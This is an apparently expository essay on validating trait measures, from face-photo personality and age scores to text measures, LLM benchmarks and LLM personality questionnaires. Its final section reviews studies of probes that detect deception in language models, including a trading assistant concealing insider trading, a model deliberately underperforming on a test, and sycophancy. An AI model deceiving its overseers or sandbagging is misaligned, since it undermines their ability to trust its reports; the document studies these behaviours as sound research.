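| Openness | 0.189 (3.6%) | 0.137 (1.9%) |

All ten correlations are positive, so the scores pass the first comparison, but the correlations are small. Kachur and colleagues calculate that the average correlation, 0.243, is enough to put two random people in the right order 58% of the time. Between 87% and 98% of the variation in each face score has no linear relationship with the questionnaire, and an economist who uses the score includes that variation in the analysis.

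Even the table's results are weaker evidence of convergence than they look, because the network was trained only to reproduce this questionnaire, and the table reports its test accuracy. If some volunteers flattered themselves in both their answers and their choice of picture, the network could have learned that pattern too. Ratings by friends or records of behaviour would be a more independent check.

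Kachur and colleagues write that they can't claim the form of the face explains everything the network picked up, and they describe a selfie as a "complex behavioural act". They also noticed that the face scores generally correlated more strongly with one another than the questionnaire scores did, and suggest picture quality as one possible reason. Among women, for example, the face scores for conscientiousness and neuroticism correlated at −0.77, while the questionnaire scores correlated at −0.51. A property of the pictures that raised one score and lowered the other would strengthen the negative correlation in this way.

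### Do the five scores behave like five traits?

The fourth comparison is possible for the Photo Big 5 because both teams published the correlations among their scores. The table gives the correlations for five of the ten pairs of scores for men.

| Pair of traits | Questionnaire, Russian volunteers | Face scores, same volunteers | Photo Big 5, MBA graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | 0.41 | 0.55 | −0.30 |
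| Agreeableness and extraversion | 0.32 | 0.34 | −0.40 |
| Conscientiousness and extraversion | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Conscientiousness and openness | −0.12 | −0.40 | 0.64 |
| Extraversion and openness | 0.25 | −0.09 | 0.74 |

Marsh and colleagues describe a simple way to summarise such a table, by correlating one column with another across all the pairs. For men, the pattern in the original face scores correlates with the questionnaire's at 0.79, while the pattern in the Photo Big 5 correlates with it at only 0.02. For women, the correlations are 0.86 and 0.50.

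The Photo Big 5 comes from an updated algorithm, trained on 128,453 people instead of about 12,000, and American MBA graduates may differ from Russian volunteers. Business schools also select their students, which can change how traits are related. But if the last column describes real personalities, agreeable men with MBAs are less conscientious than other men with MBAs, and outgoing ones are much more open to new ideas. It seems more likely that the men's scores for conscientiousness, extraversion and openness largely reflect the same thing in the pictures. Guenzel and colleagues say their correlations are consistent with the earlier study in that several pairs are clearly related, but they don't discuss the changes of sign.

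They do report other discriminant evidence. For 1,374 people at several leading business schools, they compared the face scores with grades and with results on the GMAT, the usual admissions test. The average absolute correlation was 0.06 for men and 0.09 for women, and they conclude that the scores add something that ability tests miss. That conclusion requires low correlations, but randomly generated scores would also correlate weakly with grades and GMAT results.

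Among the 414 women, however, the face score for extraversion correlated at −0.30 with the GMAT's mathematical section. In Kachur and colleagues' test data, the women's face score for extraversion correlated at only 0.27 with extraversion itself. The two samples and the two versions of the algorithm differ, so this isn't a proper test, but the second comparison is meant to detect this kind of result.

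Guenzel and colleagues also had two photographs for each of 273 people, one from a school directory and one from LinkedIn, taken eight years apart on average. A line fitted to the two sets of scores had a slope between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the trait. That is good evidence of reliability, because many of the directory photographs were black and white. They also report a slope between 0.93 and 0.96 when they force the line through zero, but this is uninformative because unrelated scores would give about the same result. The scores have averages near 0.5 and standard deviations near 0.12, so the forced slope for two unrelated sets would be 0.5² / (0.5² + 0.12²), or about 0.95.

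### Face scores and pay

For their main result, Guenzel and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the logarithm of pay in the first job after the MBA from the five face scores. They used its weights to rank everyone from least to most "desirable" personality and compared the predicted pay of the top and bottom fifths. They then added groups of controls one at a time.

| Controls so far | Pay gap, men | Pay gap, women |
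|---|---|---|
| Graduation year | 8.4% | 11.8% |
| … and race | 10.9% | 11.5% |
| … and attractiveness, expression, glasses, apparent age and image quality | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| … and age at graduation | 4.8% | 6.2% |
| … and business school | 4.3% | 4.7% |

For men, more than half of the gap disappears in the third row, which controls for how the person looks in the picture. Software estimated most of these controls imperfectly, so some of the remaining gap may also come from appearance. The last row may understate the effect of personality. If conscientious people get into better schools and earn more as a result, controlling for the school removes a real effect of personality.

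"Desirable" here means whatever goes with higher pay in this sample, so the gap can never be negative, and even random scores would produce one. Its size is easy to estimate. The weight on a random score typically misses zero by about one standard error, s. Five unrelated scores together then spread the predictions by √5 × s, and the top and bottom fifths of a normal curve have averages 2.8 standard deviations apart:

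gap from random scores ≈ 2.8 × √5 × s ≈ 6.3s

The published standard errors are at most 0.003 for men and 0.004 for women, so random scores would give gaps of no more than about 1.9% and 2.5%. The actual gaps of 4.3% and 4.7% are clearly larger, so the face scores predict something about first jobs. The draft also reports a 2.4% gap in women's pay growth over the next five years, but this could be due to chance, because the standard errors are about 0.005 and random scores could produce a gap of around 3%.

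The results for the leading business schools have the same problem. Guenzel and colleagues report gaps of 22% for 883 men and about 16% for 217 women, which hardly change when they control for grades and GMAT results. They take this as a sign that personality matters independently of academic ability. But even the lowest published standard errors (0.023 for men and 0.029 for women) imply that random scores would produce gaps of roughly 14% and 18% in samples this small. Controlling for grades wouldn't shrink those gaps either.

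The pay figures are also estimates. Revelio Labs, the company that supplied the LinkedIn data, estimated each person's pay from their job title, employer, location, experience and seniority. Two people in the same job at the same firm would therefore get about the same figure, even if one had negotiated higher pay, so the result is about which jobs people hold. This also makes it hard to interpret the draft's comparison between the gap for men and the 3.5% gap between Black and white men. The gap for men is larger, but the estimates leave out any difference in pay between people in the same job.

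The photographs may reflect success as well as predict it. Guenzel and colleagues collected them in 2023, for people who had graduated as early as 2000, and the software estimated that the average man was 34 in his picture, compared with an average age of 30 at graduation. Someone who already has a well-paid job in finance may work for a firm that pays for a professional portrait.

### Personality, or how people treat a face

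The pay gap has three possible explanations. The scores may reflect real personality, which affects how people do their jobs. They may reflect how a face strikes other people, including interviewers, who then treat the person better or worse. It is just as possible that they reflect how people choose to present themselves, which depends on money, advice and the customs of an industry.

Guenzel and colleagues give three reasons to expect a link between face and personality. Genes influence both, and so do hormones before and after birth. The third reason is social feedback. For example, people with round, childlike faces may become more agreeable because others expect it of them. Kachur and colleagues add that habitual expressions affect the face. Guenzel and colleagues leave it to other researchers to find out which mechanism is at work.

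Their best argument that the score measures personality is that its pattern partly matches earlier questionnaire studies. Extraverted-looking graduates tended to go to lower-ranked schools but get better-paid first jobs, while conscientious-looking ones tended to go to higher-ranked schools. The questionnaire studies also found that extraverts tend to do slightly worse academically but better at work. A simple preference for attractive faces would not obviously produce opposite results for school rank and pay.

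The match is looser than it sounds because Guenzel and colleagues rescaled each set of results so that its largest coefficient was 1, which removes any difference in overall size between the sets. Agreeable-looking men tended to go to better schools, while agreeable-looking women tended to go to worse ones. The five scores alone explain only 0.1% of the variation in school rank among men and 1.2% among women.

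Among men, with all the controls, one standard deviation on the face score for extraversion goes with 1.7% more pay. Suppose the personality reading is right, and this is only because the score carries some information about questionnaire extraversion. The two have a correlation of just 0.187, so one standard deviation of questionnaire extraversion should go with about 9% more pay (0.017 / 0.187). For women, the same calculation gives about 5%. These figures are rough, because the face scores overlap and the updated algorithm may follow the questionnaire more closely than the original did, but a survey of a few thousand MBA graduates could check them.

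The same survey could distinguish between these interpretations more directly if the researchers asked graduates to fill in a personality questionnaire and asked strangers to rate how outgoing each face looks.

| If the pay gap comes mainly from … | Among people with the same questionnaire score, the face score … | Among people whom strangers judge equally outgoing, it … |
|---|---|---|
| Personality | Adds little | Still predicts pay |
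| How others treat the face | Still predicts pay | Adds little |
| Self-presentation that strangers don't notice | Still predicts pay | Still predicts pay |

Noise in the questionnaire or the ratings would blur these predictions, so the survey would need several measures of each.

The 2026 version adds the finding that people tend to work in occupations that value the traits their face scores indicate, and that they earn more when the traits fit the job. One would expect this if the scores measure personality, but equally if sales managers like to hire people who look outgoing.

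Guenzel and colleagues say clearly that they are not recommending such scores for hiring. They object that employers would be judging people by features that are hard to change, and that people would have little reason to work on their personality if the effort doesn't show in their face. The objection is sound, and it is stronger if the score reflects how others already treat a face, because an employer who uses the score will then repeat that treatment and call it a measurement of character.

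### Age and survival as outside criteria

Some face classifiers make predictions that can be checked against records, such as dates of birth and death. FaceAge, which Bontempi and colleagues published in 2025, estimates age from a photograph. *Functional, molecular, and digital measurements of biological age* reports that its developers trained it on 58,851 healthy people and tested it on 4,906 people with cancer. Another review, *Skin aging*, reports that FaceAge's estimates averaged 4.79 years above the patients' actual ages and helped to predict survival for several types of cancer.

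Using dates of birth and death avoids the dispute over whether a questionnaire is the right standard. The dispute returns when someone calls the result "biological age", which is a construct, like extraversion, that no record contains. *Skin aging* mentions that FaceAge was associated with a gene linked to ageing, which is initial convergent evidence. *Improving Face Age Prediction by Using Multiple-Angle Photos*, a 2026 study that estimates age from mugshots, says it would be useful to test whether such estimates correlate with other markers of biological ageing. *Multimodal Assessment of Biological Age Following Radiation Therapy*, a study of lung-cancer patients, notes that it could not account for sun exposure or cosmetic procedures, both of which can change how old a face looks without changing the age of the lungs.

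In October 2026, *The Lancet Digital Health* published a larger project, FAHR-Face, by Fridolin Haugg and colleagues. It includes one model that estimates age and another that estimates the risk of death in cancer patients receiving radiotherapy. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study testing an AI tool using a face photograph*, Miroslaw Bober, a professor of machine learning at the University of Surrey, found the statistical link with survival convincing. The results held in a separate group of nearly 5,000 Dutch patients, and in the American test group more than half the patients with the highest risk scores died within three months.

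His objections are about what the scores mean. The model estimates age from appearance and doesn't measure any process of ageing in the body. Smiling or a change of lighting moved its estimates by about two years on average, and by much more in some cases. A shift of that size is large for tracking one person's ageing over time, as some have proposed, but matters less for ranking patients whose risks are far apart. After adjustment for other factors, the age estimate also had no significant association with survival among Black patients, although the separate survival model did. There may have been too few patients to detect an association, but the claim still lacks support for that group.

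Bober's other main objection is that the study didn't measure the judgments doctors already make about their patients' general health and fitness by looking at them. This objection applies even if the score is accurate. *Predicting cancer survival from a single selfie?* (Schwitzer, 2026) quotes Suchi Saria of Johns Hopkins University, who made a similar point to *The Washington Post*. Saria wants researchers to make the best prediction they can from what the clinician already knows, then add the face model and see how much the prediction improves.

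This discriminant test checks whether the score adds information beyond what a doctor sees at a glance. If it doesn't, the score may still be useful where no doctor is available, but we would have no reason to believe that it detects a hidden property called biological age. To pass the same test, a personality score used in hiring would need to add information beyond an ordinary interview.

### When equally good models disagree

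All these comparisons take one trained model and look outwards. But a designer who had used a different sample, or a different network to produce the embedding, would have ended up with another model, perhaps just as accurate. Measurement stability is the requirement that such models agree. Žliobaitė defines it over all the equally acceptable versions of a model, meaning those that follow the same training plan and aim to measure the same quantity. A measurement is stable if, for any two versions m₁ and m₂, any observation o and any context c in which the quantity keeps its meaning,

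m₁(o, c) ≈ m₂(o, c)

The versions may use different features internally, as long as their outputs match. The "≈" allows for harmless differences of scale, such as that between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Žliobaitė's example is the pair of models mentioned earlier that infer air temperature from chemical sensors. Both are linear regressions that use the same two humidity readings, but each also uses gas sensors that the other doesn't. Žliobaitė trained them on early data and tested them on later data, after a gap, so that the sensors' behaviour had time to drift. Three standard checks gave no reason to prefer either model.

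- **Accuracy:** their average squared errors were similar, both in the training period and later.
- **Calibration:** the ranges that each model gave for its predictions contained the true temperature about as often as they should, with no consistent difference between the models.
- **Robustness:** when Žliobaitė added random noise to the inputs, both models became less accurate at about the same rate.

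None of these checks revealed the disagreement described earlier, which changed with the temperature. This can happen, for example, if one model reads a degree too high on cold days and a degree too low on hot days, while another does the opposite. Their average squared errors would be identical, a range of two degrees either side of each prediction would always contain the true temperature, and noise would harm both equally. But the models would always differ by two degrees, and which one read higher would depend on the weather. All three checks would miss this because they compare each model with the truth, not with the other model.

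D'Amour and colleagues had already described the underlying problem, which they call underspecification. Žliobaitė summarises their work as showing that many models can have about the same predictive performance and still differ in their internal structure or in how they behave in use. The training data and the accuracy test don't contain enough information to choose between them. Measurement stability applies this idea to the quantity being measured. Žliobaitė argues that if acceptable versions disagree systematically, the fault lies with the procedure, which hasn't defined what it measures, rather than with one of the versions.

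That conclusion is a little harsh for temperature, because a thermometer can show which model is closer on a given day. Žliobaitė also goes too far in calling stability independent of accuracy. If two models have typical errors of one degree each, they can't typically disagree by more than two degrees on the same data. Highly accurate models must therefore agree closely, but trait classifiers have low accuracy, which doesn't guarantee that they agree.

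The earlier formula relating a score, a label and a trait also gives the range of possible correlations between two scores for the same trait. Suppose each score correlates at 0.30 with the trait, which is better than most of Kachur and colleagues' results. The product of the two correlations is 0.09, and the square root in the formula is √(0.91 × 0.91), or 0.91. The two scores can therefore correlate with each other anywhere from −0.82 (0.09 − 0.91) to 1 (0.09 + 0.91).

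| Correlation of each score with the trait | Lowest possible correlation between the scores |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.82 |
| 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.71 | About 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 |

The lower limit for 0.30 describes an extreme case in which both scores contain the same small amount of information about extraversion, but one adds a large bonus for, say, a bright picture and the other subtracts the same amount. If brightness is unrelated to extraversion in the sample, the two scores are equally accurate but rank most people in nearly opposite orders.

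In a more ordinary case, the two scores have nothing in common except the trait, and their correlation is 0.09. If one employer interviewed the top tenth of applicants on the first score and another used the second, only about 13% of the people on one list would also be on the other, even though each employer could truthfully say that its software predicts extraversion with a correlation of 0.30.

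### Testing for stability

To test a trait classifier, an auditor needs the training data or the designers' help.

1. List the choices that shouldn't affect what the score measures, such as which people were in the training sample, which network produced the embedding and which of a person's photographs the software used.
2. Train ten or more versions that differ in those choices, and keep the ones that are about equally accurate.
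3. Score the same new people with every version. Report the correlations between versions, and how many of the top tenth they have in common.
4. Check whether the disagreements follow age, sex, attractiveness, brightness or the source of the picture. A pattern suggests which feature the versions weight differently, and the auditor can then edit that feature in a set of pictures to make sure.

The first step takes judgment. If one version learns from questionnaires and another from friends' ratings, a designer could say that both measure extraversion or that they measure different things. It is better to decide before seeing the results, because a designer whose versions disagree will be tempted to say that they were never meant to measure the same thing.

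Retrained classifiers can also agree for reasons unrelated to the trait. Many of the classifiers in earlier sections are regressions on an embedding, and the standard fitting method gives practically the same weights every time it runs on the same data. Rerunning it with a new random seed would produce near-perfect but uninformative agreement, so the auditor has to change the sample or the embedding. Even then, versions trained on pictures from the same two websites may agree closely because they have all learned to recognise the website. High stability shows that a procedure measures something consistently, but the auditor still has to compare the score with other measures to identify what it measures.

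The Photo Big 5 would be a good first case for this comparison. The same team built the original and updated versions to predict the same five traits, but the two algorithms produced opposite correlations between agreeableness and conscientiousness in different groups of men. Running both on the same photographs would show how much of that reversal comes from differences between the groups and how much from the retraining.

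## Testing trait scores drawn from text and scores given to language models

Researchers often estimate people's trust, ideology or personality from their posts, speeches and letters instead of from pictures. They also give trait scores to language models. The earlier checks apply to both kinds of score, but text has its own confounds, and it can be hard to say what a correct label for a language model would be.

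### How a text gets a trait score

One method, also used for faces, is to fit a regression that predicts a label, such as the writer's questionnaire score, from the text's embedding. Another method, which needs no labels, is to embed a reference text, such as a party's manifesto, and score each speech by its cosine similarity to the manifesto. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. More recently, researchers have given a language model a written definition of a trait, such as trust, and asked it to rate every document. Its ratings may reflect the impression such writing gives people in general, as language models' judgments of faces did.

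With any of these methods, topic, style or length can stand in for the construct. If extraverts write more about parties, a model that responds to party words will give a shy caterer a high score. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, criticise the habit of taking a convenient quantity such as cosine similarity and renaming it "novelty" or "bias". They split each embedding into a part c that carries the construct and a part z that carries everything else:

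cosine = (c₁·c₂ + z₁·z₂) / ( √(|c₁|² + |z₁|²) × √(|c₂|² + |z₂|²) )

Suppose a researcher defines a scientific paper's novelty as one minus the cosine similarity between its embedding and an earlier paper's. Each embedding joins a vector c, which represents the paper's idea and has length 1, to a vector z, which represents its topic and has length 3. A paper with an entirely new idea on the same topic has c₁·c₂ = 0 and z₁·z₂ = 9, so its similarity is 9/10 and its novelty is 0.1. A paper that repeats the old idea in the vocabulary of an unrelated field has a similarity of 1/10 and a novelty of 0.9. The score ranks the two papers in the wrong order because topic accounts for most of each embedding's squared length.

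Li and colleagues also prove more generally that if the construct and the other factors are independent and follow the same normal distribution, mixing them by a rotation leaves the distribution of texts unchanged. Training on text alone therefore can't separate the construct from such a mixture. Adding labels can, but training then favors any feature that predicts the labels, as it does with faces.

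### A protocol for text measures

Li and colleagues propose a protocol with three phases: defining the construct, designing the measure, and testing it with five sets of results that they call Validity Cards.

1. **Define the construct.** Write down what it includes and excludes, and list the nuisance factors, such as topic and length. Collect texts that experts agree are high, low or borderline. Score them, and ask independent experts whether the ranking is plausible and which cues seem to produce it.
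2. **Design the measure.** Cut irrelevant passages, replace names with placeholders, or delete the directions in the embedding that predict topic. Another option is to have a language model rewrite each text without the construct but on the same topic, and subtract the rewritten text's score from the original's.
3. **Card 1, stability.** Score the same texts with similar encoders and reworded prompts, and report how well the results agree.
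4. **Card 2, convergent validity.** Compare the score with an independent measure, such as expert ratings.
5. **Card 3, discriminant and incremental validity.** Try to predict the score from the nuisance factors alone. Then check whether the score helps to predict a human label once those factors are in the model.
6. **Card 4, known groups.** Check that the score separates the high examples from the low ones. This card is optional.
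7. **Card 5, outcomes.** Test whether the score predicts what the theory says it should, and add an outcome that it shouldn't predict.

The subtraction in step 2 applies the counterfactual-image method to text and has the same weakness. If the rewriting also makes an angry speech calmer and shorter, the difference in score will also reflect the changes in anger and length.

Li and colleagues tried Cards 1 and 3 on GoEmotions, a collection of online comments that people had labelled by emotion. Their score was the estimated probability that a comment expressed gratitude. Eight versions of the measure had AUCs between 0.94 and 0.97, and agreement between single versions was 0.85, where 1 is perfect. Length and style explained only 2% of the variation in the score, but topic explained 78%. Adding the score to these nuisance factors raised the AUC for predicting the human label from 0.966 to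 0.983.

The 78% is hard to interpret as evidence against the gratitude measure because the topic measure came from word counts. In a comment that consists of "Thanks!!", the word that sets the topic also expresses the gratitude, so the test can't distinguish a confound from the construct. An auditor could remove thanking words from the topic measure and repeat the test, or look for comments that contain thanking words without gratitude, or gratitude without thanking words. Li and colleagues found one such comment, a sarcastic "thank you" to someone the writer called ungrateful, which the gratitude measure wrongly scored as grateful. That error is clearer evidence than the 78% that the measure relies on wording.

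Li and colleagues did not run the full protocol on a new dataset, so nobody has yet shown how well it works. They used similar criteria to grade 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 that proposed measures of social constructs. Eleven gave full evidence of reliability, one fully showed agreement with an independent measure, and none fully showed that its score was distinct from nuisance factors. The exact counts are provisional because independent raters have not yet double-coded the papers.

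### What repeated AI measurements can identify

When a language model does the rating, a researcher can produce a new measure by changing a few words of the prompt. In *The Measurement Revolution?*, a review for economists, Dell and Rambachan (2026) warn that the choice of model and prompt can change the size of a result and even its sign. They cite a replication of annotation tasks from 21 published studies, in which a few reworded prompts could make almost any hypothesis look statistically significant. A natural response is to run several models and see whether they agree.

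Under strict conditions, agreement can reveal how accurate each model is without any human labels. Suppose three models each decide whether a text expresses trust. Model j is right with probability qⱼ, whether the true answer is yes or no, and the models make their mistakes independently. Two models then agree when both are right or both are wrong. Let A₁₂ be the share of texts on which models 1 and 2 agree, and let sⱼ = 2qⱼ − 1. A little algebra gives

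2A₁₂ − 1 = s₁s₂

The three pairs of models give three such equations, and their solution for model 1 is

s₁ = √( (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1) )

If every pair agrees on 68% of the texts, s₁ is 0.6 and the model is right 80% of the time. The general result that Dell and Rambachan describe also allows a model to have different error rates for yes and no, but it still requires each model to do better than chance and the errors to be independent once the true answer is fixed.

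The calculation fails when the models share errors. Suppose 15% of the texts, such as sarcastic ones, fool all three models, and independent errors on the rest bring each model's accuracy down to the same 80%. Each pair agrees on about 91% of the texts, and the formula puts each model's accuracy at 95%, so the researcher would mistake shared errors for evidence of accuracy.

Dell and Rambachan give good reasons to expect the models' errors to be correlated. The leading models have similar designs and tuning, and their training data overlap. Developers also train some of them on the output of others. Studies using questions with known answers have found that models tend to get the same ones wrong, and that the more capable models' errors are more alike. Adding a fourth model of the same kind would therefore help little. Researchers can instead use such questions to estimate how strongly the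 errors might be correlated. They can then report a range of results and how strong the correlation would have to be to overturn their conclusion.

Even if the three models made independent errors, they might all be detecting friendliness instead of the intended trait. The calculation would then give their accuracy at detecting friendliness. Dell and Rambachan similarly argue that a measure of trust should capture trust itself and not simply reproduce income or the quality of institutions.

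Dell and Rambachan prefer to have people label a random sample carefully and use it to correct the model's bias:

corrected average = average AI score for all texts + average of (human label − AI score) in the sample

Suppose a model flags 30% of 100,000 letters as trusting. In a random sample of 500, it flags 31% and trained readers flag 24%, a difference of 7 points, so the corrected figure is 30 − 7 = 23%. This correction works however biased the model is, since a poor model only widens the margin of error. But it corrects the scores towards the readers' written definition, so if that definition counts politeness as trust, the corrected figure will include letters that are merely polite.

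### What a benchmark score measures

Researchers score language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions often named after an ability such as "mathematical reasoning". A model can score well for reasons other than that ability, such as having seen the questions in training or handling the format unusually well. Some studies have found that changing the names in an arithmetic problem can shift scores a great deal, even though the mathematics stays the same.

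Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to separate models' abilities from a likely confound, model size. Kearns used scores for 4,395 openly available models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles that includes detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. The scores came from a public leaderboard that stopped accepting models in March 2025, so they don't cover the current generation of models.

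Kearns started with factor analysis, which psychologists use to explain many test scores by a few unobserved abilities:

score on a subtask = sum of (weight × ability) + error specific to that subtask

One factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the subtasks shared. The logarithm of a model's size explained 47% of the variation in this factor, and Kearns concluded that the factor was a proxy for size. Kearns therefore proposed a "structured capabilities model" with two changes. Each ability now depends partly on the logarithm of size, and an S-shaped curve relates ability to score, levelling off at the score expected from guessing and at a perfect score. The three largest factors in this model account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. They seem to correspond to simple counting and parsing, judgments about meaning, and problems with several steps.

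The results in the thesis suggest that the S-shaped curve exposed the dominant factor as an illusion, although the thesis credits the inclusion of size. With the curve and no information about size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as with size included. Adding size improved the two measures of fit that penalise complexity and slightly worsened the others.

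Size is also a different kind of confound from camera height. A larger model may score higher because it is more able, much as older children do on intelligence tests. When Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict, the average correlation between subtasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. The number of parameters therefore does not explain most of what the subtasks have in common.

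Kearns also hid one subtask at a time and predicted the highest scores on it from the other 18. The structured model's average squared error was 1.16, against 1.47 for an existing method and 3.56 for size alone. The advantage over the existing method is not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it comes from one subtask on the order of events. The much larger error for size alone is another sign that the estimated abilities reflect more than size.

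To show that a benchmark measures mathematical reasoning, its designers could use Campbell and Fiske's second comparison. Among models of similar size, the benchmark's scores should correlate more strongly with scores on a mathematics test in a different format than with scores on a sarcasm test.

### Personality questionnaires and behaviour

Researchers also give language models personality questionnaires written for people. The scores can look orderly without predicting what a model does. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) found that telling models to be agreeable strongly raised their agreeableness scores (a regression coefficient of 3.95) but hardly affected how often they gave way to a user's opinion (0.03).

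Broad traits predict specific acts only weakly in people too, so much the same team then asked whether the questionnaire was the problem. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) compared the Big Five with questions about one particular behaviour, such as whether the model intends to flip cards carefully in a card game. They tested 11 models on four tasks. The Big Five predicted almost nothing. Of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, three gave statistically significant results, when chance alone would produce about four, and only one of the three was in the expected direction.

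Answers to the specific questions correlated more strongly with behaviour, as long as they were still in the conversation when the task began. The table shows the correlations.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its own confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Giving way to others' opinions (sycophancy) | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Taking risks in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
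| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The average for the first three tasks in the same conversation was 0.40, which is similar to results for people. But the link for sycophancy disappeared when the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations. The models' answers about sycophancy were fairly consistent across conversations (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour was not (−0.02). Answering the questions most likely changed the behaviour that followed. An auditor who wants to predict how a model will act in use should therefore give the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations.

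The negative figures for implicit bias mean that a model gave more stereotyped responses when it expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as support for their theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same pattern. That is possible, but a theory is harder to refute if positive correlations on three tasks and a negative one on the fourth all count as support for it.

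Each of these correlations comes from about 54 runs of one model, with differences in the system prompt, the amount of randomness and other settings. A model with a perfectly stable character would give nearly the same answers in every run, so its answers would correlate with nothing. The Big Five result therefore doesn't show whether a model that scores high on agreeableness behaves more agreeably than one that scores low. Testing that would require comparing many models, as personality research compares many people.

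A human-like pattern of answers also doesn't show that a language model has the traits a questionnaire asks about, because a model can learn how people's answers correlate without having those traits. Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Beyond Persona Prompting*, trained small additions to two language models on questionnaire answers from 15,775 people. The simulated respondents reproduced the human five-factor pattern fairly well, even on questions left out of the training.

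### Do deception probes track intent?

Researchers also train probes to detect deception from a model's internal activity rather than from its answers. An auditor needs to test whether such a probe tracks an intent to deceive or the topic and wording of its training examples.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, studied a design that controls for topic. The researchers tell a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then give it the same factual statement in both cases. A probe then has to identify from the model's activity which instruction the model received. The researchers leave out the last few words of the statement so that the probe can't learn whether it was true.

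On ten collections of more realistic deception, the standard probe had an average AUC of 0.689. The results ranged from 0.984 to 0.374, so on one collection it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones. Probes trained on examples from the same collection as the test reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Natarajan and colleagues also trained 2,000 probes with different settings. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance, compared with 2.5% for the choice of factual statements.

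Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes capture intent and not content. The 2.5% is good evidence that the probes don't track the topic of the statements, but the 70.6% could equally mean that each probe detects traces of its own instruction. If all the probes tracked a single intent to deceive, the wording of the instruction should matter much less. They answer that there are different kinds of deception, such as bluffing and concealment, and that each needs its own probe. Choosing the best such probe for each collection raised the average AUC to 0.797. However, they chose after seeing the results, and the best of many probes will beat the standard one partly by luck.

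Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it in three new settings. Its AUC was 0.874 when a simulated trading assistant had to confirm whether it had used inside information, 0.706 when the assistant reported on its trades, and 0.606 when a model deliberately did badly on a test. Probes trained on the new settings reached AUCs between 0.869 and 0.950 using only directions found in the role-play data. The role-play data therefore contained directions that were useful in the new settings, but the original probe gave its largest weights to directions that did not carry over.

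Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe 100 of these directions and pick out the ones that seemed to represent deception in general. Limiting the probe to 19 of them raised its score from 0.706 to 0.881 on the trading reports, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on the deliberate failures. This suggests that the first probe relied partly on surface features of the role-play examples. The evidence comes from one model, and the researchers did not test how changing the directions affects it.

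All these AUCs rely on the labels being right. In Yoo and Skapars's study, OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled the responses as honest, deceptive or ambiguous, and the researchers dropped the ambiguous ones, which made the task easier because only the clearer cases remained. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that labelling poses a more basic problem. They define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something, so labelling a response as strategic deception requires knowing what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

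Smith and colleagues give examples in which it is uncertain whether a model's false statement is a lie. One prompt from MASK, a collection of honesty tests, casts the model as a secret service agent who must tell the President whether documents are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured the President that they were, but it also described the agent's posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. MASK would label the response dishonest, although the model may have treated the prompt as a request for fiction. Models nearly always dropped such characters when Smith and colleagues told them they could stop role-playing. The effect of a prompt that told Gemini it was Qwen, a different company's model, was much harder to undo. Smith and colleagues suggest that this prompt changed what the model took to be true, in which case "I am Qwen" would be a mistake rather than a lie.

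The problem affects both probe studies. Natarajan and colleagues' probe scored 0.374 on a collection that is part of MASK, so errors in the probe, the labels or both could explain the score. Smith and colleagues raise the same doubt about the trading scenario, in which the model plays a trading assistant called Alpha. Labelling statements the model knows are false would be easier than labelling deceptive intent, but it still requires knowing what the model believes. The label is much clearer when a model writes out a plan to deceive, but a probe trained on such cases may learn to recognise explicit talk of deception rather than deception itself.

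Smith and colleagues' most practical suggestion comes from research on animals. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs to go out, then play in the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner clearly doesn't believe it, it has probably learned a habit and isn't trying to deceive. An auditor can run a similar test on a model by changing only whether the listener in the prompt already knows the truth. If the model gives the same false answer in both versions, it is more likely to be giving a trained response than trying to mislead. Pairs in which the answer changes would test a probe better than most existing examples, because the two prompts would share a topic and nearly all their wording.
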